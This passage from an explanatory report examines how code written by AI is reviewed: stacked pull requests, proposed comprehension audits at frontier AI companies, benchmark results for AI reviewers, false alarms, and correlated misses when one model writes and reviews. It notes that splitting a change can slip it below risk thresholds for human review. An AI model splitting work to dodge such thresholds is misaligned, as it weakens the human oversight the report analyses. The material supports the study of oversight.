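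This comparison doesn't show that stacking delays a project. A developer who doesn't split a large task will submit one very large change, not a small standalone one, and the large change might have taken even longer. In the study, when the first change in a stack drew a lot of discussion, the later ones tended to as well, so a team that counts each part as an independent small review will misjudge the work.

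Splitting a large change into several pull requests can hide faults that lie between the parts. Suppose one pull request adds a function to the online shop that returns a 10% discount as 0.10, and the next one calls it as if it returned 10. Each diff looks reasonable alone. A 12-file change has 66 pairs of files that might be inconsistent. Dividing it into three pull requests of four files each leaves only 18 of those pairs within a single pull request, and a reviewer can see the other 48 only by comparing one pull request with another. Different reviewers may even approve the two conflicting pull requests.

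Splitting a large change can also defeat the rules for choosing what people read. Meta's risk score rises with size, among other factors, so ten small changes may each fall below a threshold that the combined change would exceed. The same code would then be merged with less human review. A team that routes changes by risk should score the whole stack as well as each change in it.

The most promising splits separate changes that need judgment from those that don't. If an agent renames a function in 300 files and changes how discounts are rounded in the same pull request, the reviewer has to search for the rounding change among hundreds of trivial edits. If the agent puts them in two pull requests, an automated check can confirm that the rename altered nothing else, and the reviewer can give full attention to the 15 lines that change the rounding. Rahman and colleagues likewise recommend that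 tools check whether a pull request makes sense as a unit, not only how large it is.

### Comprehension audits

Another approach is to sample the work and check whether anybody understands it, rather than whether somebody reviewed each change. Bodkin and colleagues proposed these comprehension audits in October 2026 for the companies that develop the most advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the code. The audits sample contributions, such as finished experiments or new parts of a training system, each of which may consist of many pull requests or hundreds of simultaneous agent runs.

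Independent auditors choose a contribution and study its code and records before they notify the people responsible. Soon afterwards they hold a meeting of about 90 minutes, similar to an oral thesis exam. The contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them must be able to give a good answer. They don't have to explain why a trained AI model behaves as it does, because no one in the field knows.

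The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the contributors must stop developing the contribution until they can show that they understand it, and the company must hold back any release that depends on it until then. Teams that fail repeatedly lose their permission to release.

A small sample can reveal a widespread problem. If a share f of contributions would fail and the auditors pick n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

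P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose a quarter of a company's contributions are ones that nobody understands. The chance that 17 random audits all miss them is 0.75^17, or less than 1%. If only 5% of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding at least one, and it takes 90 audits to reach 99%.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognize every failure. If they recognize only half, and a quarter of contributions should fail, 17 audits have about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. Even if auditors do recognize every failure, 17 passes out of 17 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

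Audits are much less suited to finding individual defects. If one contribution in 1,000 contains a disastrous error, 17 random audits have less than a 2% chance of selecting it. People can also understand the purpose and design of their code and still overlook a mistake in it, as programmers often do with code they write by hand. An audit is better seen as a test of whether a company's staff still know what they have built with its other safeguards in place. Auditing may also change how staff behave between audits. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

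Contributors might study the code just before the meeting. Bodkin and colleagues would counter this by giving short notice, asking unexpected follow-up questions and searching the records for signs that contributors understood the code when it was approved. These measures should catch superficial preparation, but an able engineer with two days' notice and a good AI tutor could probably learn a modest contribution well enough to pass. The company would then at least have someone who understood the code, though later than it should have.

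Auditors might also be lenient because they depend on the company for income or access. The proposed remedy is outside auditors whom the company does not select. Engineers might take the blame for code that their managers pressed them to produce faster than anyone could read it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore make understanding a collective duty and forbid penalties for individuals. These rules may be hard to enforce when a poor answer in a meeting can delay a major release.

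The most basic objection is that human understanding may be unnecessary if AI can review AI's work well enough. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown that such review is adequate for systems that help build their own successors, so people should have to understand the work until somebody does. This reply is less compelling for an ordinary online shop, where mistakes can usually be reversed. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that other software companies could adapt the idea, but say this needs further research.

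No company has tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's. They acknowledge that if everyone passed, it would be unclear whether the staff were well informed or the test was ineffective. To find out, a company could include some engineers who had never worked on the contribution, give them the same few days to prepare, and see whether the auditors could tell them apart from those who had.

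## AI reviewers and how they change what people do

Checking whether people understand code would matter less if AI reliably caught the defects that people miss. Several studies in 2026 tested AI reviewers on changes with known bugs, and others examined what developers do with AI review comments.

### From diff to comment

The simplest AI reviewer gives a language model the diff and asks for comments. Newer ones gather more context first. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how CodeRabbit copies the repository and maps the dependencies within the code. CodeRabbit also uses the output of more than 25 conventional code checkers, the project's past issues and lessons from developers' earlier replies, and it can search the web for a library's documentation. For the online shop's discount change, a tool like this could find the checkout page that uses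 the discount function, even though the page isn't in the diff.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, recorded the steps that ten models took as they reviewed code. Reading and searching made up 75% of the steps, and running code only 8%. Review length varied by model. Half of GPT-5.6 Sol's reviews ended by step 17, and half of Claude Opus 5's by step 35. In one task, Opus 5 retrieved about 25 archived web pages, ran the changed program, and reported that it worked on only two of the nine pages tested.

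The tool then has to select which possible defects to report. One approach uses several models to propose comments and another model, a validator, to check them. *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) found that adding reviewer models caught more of the important bugs but also raised more false alarms. The validator removed false alarms but sometimes also removed comments about real bugs.

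An AI reviewer's instructions also affect what it reports. The standard review prompt in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool encourages models to report only important findings. When Yang, He and colleagues asked for a more comprehensive list, Claude Opus 4.8's average review grew from 2.8 findings to 4.7, and the share of known bugs among its first five findings rose from 58% to 64%.

A project's rules determine whether an AI reviewer can approve a change or only advise. On GitHub, its approval counts towards the required number only if that option is turned on for the repository, and Meta allows AI approval for narrow categories of change. Kamalı and colleagues propose using AI at every stage, from writing the pull request description to learning from finished reviews, while people still make the main decisions. Yang, He and colleagues think the evidence supports leaving people out only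 for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm.

### What false alarms cost

*CR-Bench* (2026) reports that AI reviewers tend either to miss critical defects or to produce many comments that nobody can act on. Engineers who used such tools said the noise made them less productive.

Suppose the shop's AI reviewer posts 4 comments on each of the day's 30 changes, and 30 of the 120 comments are right. At two minutes per comment, checking the 90 false alarms takes 3 hours, which is half of the team's reviewing time and long enough to read 1,200 lines. At four minutes per comment, it takes all 6 hours.

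A stricter filter might leave 30 comments a day, 20 of them right. At two minutes each, the false alarms would then take only 20 minutes to check, but the team would lose the comments on 10 real defects. To keep those, it would have to check 80 more false alarms, which is 16 minutes per defect. Lucent's inspections typically took almost two person-hours for each defect found. A tool that is wrong three times out of four can therefore still be worth using if people keep checking its comments. If they start skipping comments because so many are false alarms, they will skip some of the correct ones too.

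The price can be much higher in security review. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested models on real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. They also ran two of the models inside security tools made by their vendors:

| Model and setting | Vulnerabilities found | Average findings per change |
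|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, general coding tool | 73.8% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's security tool | 81.5% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general coding tool | 55.8% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's security tool | 47.5% | 1.2 |

Anthropic's tool found 20 more of the known vulnerabilities in 260 changes, but it also produced about 1,500 more findings, or roughly 77 for each additional vulnerability. Some of those findings may be real flaws that the researchers weren't looking for rather than false alarms, but someone would still have to read them.

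### Detection of known defects

Four benchmarks from 2026 test AI reviewers on changes with known problems. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) measures whether AI reviewers raise the same issues as human reviewers did. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), Pereira, Sinha and colleagues traced reported bugs back to the pull requests that introduced them. Yang, He and colleagues used equal numbers of bugs that people caught during review and bugs discovered after the merge. Yang, Yang and colleagues used only vulnerabilities.

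| Study | Known problems | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Issues raised by human reviewers | About 40% |
| Pereira and colleagues | 584 bugs | About 33% for the strongest systems |
| Yang, He and colleagues | 1,000 bugs | 71.9% for the best model, in its first five findings |
| Yang, Yang and colleagues | 265 vulnerabilities | 32.5% to 78.1% across eight models |

These percentages come from different defects, models and scoring rules, so they can't be used to rank the tools. The choice of product also matters a great deal. In Pereira and colleagues' test, Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the bugs.

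The results also go out of date quickly. In Yang, He and colleagues' test, detection rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, to 71.9% with Opus 5 in July. The second figure may understate what Opus 5 can do, because only 37 of 40 sampled tasks contained a concrete bug that a reviewer could detect from the available context.

None of the four is a vendor's advertisement for its own reviewer, although most of Yang and He's team work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The team ran its main comparison in Copilot's command-line tool, and the best model in that comparison came from Anthropic. Vendors' own detection figures are harder to use. For example, the figures for CodeRabbit conflict, at 82% and 44%.

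AI reviewers have some of the same difficulties as people. Yang, He and colleagues found that AI reviewers detected fewer bugs in larger changes. Their estimate implies that a bug with a 70% chance of detection would have about a 58% chance in a change one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale of lines). AI reviewers also did worse when a change mixed several kinds of file and when a bug was not visible in the diff alone.

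The models' performance was up to 25.5% lower on 800 tasks from two private company repositories than on tasks from public projects. Fewer of the private bugs were visible in the diff (23%, compared with 46% of the public ones), but this explained only a fifth of the gap. Another possible cause is that the models had seen some of the public bugs, or their fixes, during training. The private code cannot have been in the training data, so the private results are probably a better guide for a company considering an AI reviewer.

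When AI reviewers miss a defect, they have usually opened the file that contains it. In the public projects, they opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In the vulnerability study, in 68% of misses, the reviewer flagged a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A developer who investigates such a comment may discover the real problem, or may correctly conclude that the comment is wrong and merge the flaw.

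### How often developers act on the comments

Lin and colleagues collected 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had replied to in 239 open-source projects up to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, took 7.3% to a colleague for discussion and rejected 56.3%. In 58% of the rejections, the comment was wrong, redundant or outside the scope of the change. In the rest, the developer had chosen the criticized design on purpose or preferred it.

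False alarms in the strict sense, where the reported problem did not exist, made up 24% of comments with replies. Comments about the code's behavior were invalid more often than comments about maintainability (36% against 25%), so CodeRabbit was less reliable on the subject that matters most for catching bugs. However, the acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month.

But developers replied to only 9% of CodeRabbit's comments in these projects, and people may be more likely to reply when they disagree. Suppose that, out of 100 comments, developers act on 60 without replying, ignore 30, and reply to 10, accepting 4 and rejecting 6. The acceptance rate among replies is 40%, although developers acted on 64% of the comments.

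In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) measured how often people marked AI reviewers' comments as resolved on GitHub, which does not require a reply. In a sample of 54,713 comments from Python projects, people resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. However, people can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code, or change the code and leave the comment unresolved. Of the 470 unresolved discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, 114 ended with the developer accepting the comment.

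Only 18% of Copilot's resolved comments concerned functional defects, compared with 88% or more for Cursor and Codex, so its higher rate doesn't show that it finds more bugs. Many of its other resolved comments asked for better documentation or a different approach, and agreeing to rewrite a sentence is easier than confirming that a calculation is wrong.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers whole reviews rather than comments, using 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects from before generative AI to the arrival of AI agents as reviewers. Two of the three groups of projects reached decisions faster when agents started the review or several agents took part. However, most combinations of people and AI had more signs of a poor review process ("review smells") than human review alone.

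Both measures are questionable. The study divides review time by the size of the change, so a 1,000-line change that waits a day counts as ten times faster than a 100-line change that waits just as long. Reviews with agents tended to involve larger changes, which could make them look faster. One of the smells is having the same reviewer on at least half of an author's pull requests, so an AI reviewer that a project runs on everything will always produce this smell, however many defects it finds.

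### Experiments with human reviewers

An AI reviewer can also affect what human reviewers find. In 2024, OpenAI reported on CriticGPT, a model it had trained to critique code written by ChatGPT. People who used it wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented problems than the model's own. That work is now mostly of historical interest because the models were from the GPT-4 era.

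An independent experiment had less encouraging results. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small Java and Python programs with planted problems. Most of the problems were weaknesses in structure or documentation, but some were logic bugs. For each program, a developer started with no comments, a review written by GPT-4, or a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers presented as AI-generated. The analysis covers 24 reviews for each of these three starting points.

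Developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems, both without help and with GPT-4's review. GPT-4 had listed an average of 42% before they began. If developers had kept all of those and searched as well as they did unaided, they would have ended up with about 71%, assuming their misses were independent of GPT-4's. Either GPT-4 mostly found problems that people would have found anyway, or people searched less once they had its list.

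The locations of their comments support the second explanation. Developers working alone commented on 484 different lines in total, while those who started with GPT-4's review commented on only 371, mostly lines the review had pointed out. Developers who started with the review reported more problems (11.8 on average, compared with 7.7), but the additional ones were mostly minor.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect on detection. For a problem that developers would find half the time unaided, the 95% interval for the rate with GPT-4's help is roughly 33% to 66%. Current AI reviewers also find much more than GPT-4 did. The third group gives some idea of what happens when the AI's list is complete. Those developers typically reported every planted problem because they kept the problems on the list, but they saved no time, since they still had to understand each comment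 and check it against the code.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own, so that it cannot influence where they look for defects. Developers may not like this. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared a tool that presented its review at the start with one that answered questions on demand. Developers generally preferred getting the review at the start, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference does not show which version helped them find more defects.

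There is a good case for combining human and AI reviewers if the humans keep searching for defects themselves. Yang, He and colleagues found that human reviewers were better at catching maintainability problems, while AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. A person who only checks the AI's list is likely to find few of the problems the AI missed.

### When both reviewers miss the same defect

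Suppose a person misses 40% of defects and an AI reviewer misses 30%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%. But some defects are hard for everyone, so the AI reviewer will probably miss a larger share of the ones that the person missed:

| Share of the person's misses that the AI also misses | Defects that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 30% (independent) | 12% |
| 50% | 20% |
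| 75% (the maximum) | 30% |

The maximum is 75% because the AI reviewer misses only 30 of every 100 defects. If all 30 are among the 40 that the person misses, the person catches nothing that the AI doesn't, and two and a half times as many defects escape as would if their misses were independent.

Yang, He and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much the bugs missed by human and AI reviewers actually overlap. Opus 5 missed 20.4% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8% of those they had missed, so it was about 1.75 times as likely to miss a bug that people had also missed. With the same ratio, about 16% of defects would get past both reviewers in the example, instead of 12%.

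The true overlap is probably greater, because the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. For the same reason, the study's estimate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs is probably too high. The estimate also assumes that human reviewers catch half of the bugs, a figure that resulted from how the researchers chose the tasks.

Adding more AI reviewers does not remove the overlap. All eight models in the vulnerability study missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws. If their misses had been independent, all eight would have been expected to miss only about 0.05 of a flaw in common. Three of the models together found 238 flaws, and the other five added only 4. Yang, Yang and colleagues cannot tell whether the 23 were difficult, whether the models share gaps from similar training data, or whether the scoring was too strict. Anthropic's security tool found 6 of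 the 22 it attempted, so a longer search could find some of them.

All of these calculations assume that the person still catches 60% of defects when the AI's comments are on the screen. If the person only checks those comments, 30% of defects escape, no matter how much the two reviewers' abilities differ. If the person also wrongly dismisses a tenth of the AI's correct comments, 37% escape, which is only slightly better than the 40% the person would miss alone.

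### When the same model writes and reviews

The overlap might be greatest when the same model writes a change and reviews it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) reports that several agents, including Copilot and Codex, now both write and review pull requests. It calls review "closed-loop" when AI is on both sides, though a person may also have reviewed the change.

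*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming-contest problems, then review their own and each other's solutions. The reviewer could not run the code and returned either the original solution or a corrected one. Hidden tests determined which solutions were right.

| Writer and reviewer | Right before review | Right after review | Wrong solutions fixed | Right solutions broken |
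|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reviewed by Claude | 106 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 |
| Claude, reviewed by GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 of 10 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 of 33 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by Claude | 83 | 104 | 26 of 33 | 5 |

GPT-5.5 fixed almost two thirds of its own wrong solutions, so a model can clearly correct some of its own mistakes. Claude fixed a few more of them, but it was also the better programmer, so the difference may come from its ability rather than from a different point of view. When both models reviewed Claude's solutions, GPT-5.5 fixed no more of the wrong ones than Claude did, and it did more harm by rewriting ones that already worked. Only 10 of Claude's solutions were wrong, so this comparison could easily miss a real advantage for either reviewer.

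Contest problems also differ from pull requests in that each solution is a single file and the problem statement is complete and correct. The experiment therefore could not show what happens when the writer and reviewer misunderstand a vague request in the same way.

Yang, He and colleagues tested a related idea on real bugs by combining three reviews into one. Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol found 68.0% of the bugs that people had caught before the code was merged and 53.6% of those found later. When the reviews came from different models, the figures were 66.8% and 52.8%. Mixing models therefore brought no visible benefit, although the mixture may have included weaker reviewers. The bugs date from 2015 to 2026, so people must have written much of the code, and the test provides little evidence of how well a model finds its own errors.

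A reviewer can also repeat the writer's mistake by trusting the writer's description of the code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request description both stated what a condition was supposed to do, but the condition did something else. An agent that writes the code, the comment and the description could easily produce the same mismatch. Using a different model for the review would not have helped in the Selenium case, because every model tested accepted the description as accurate.
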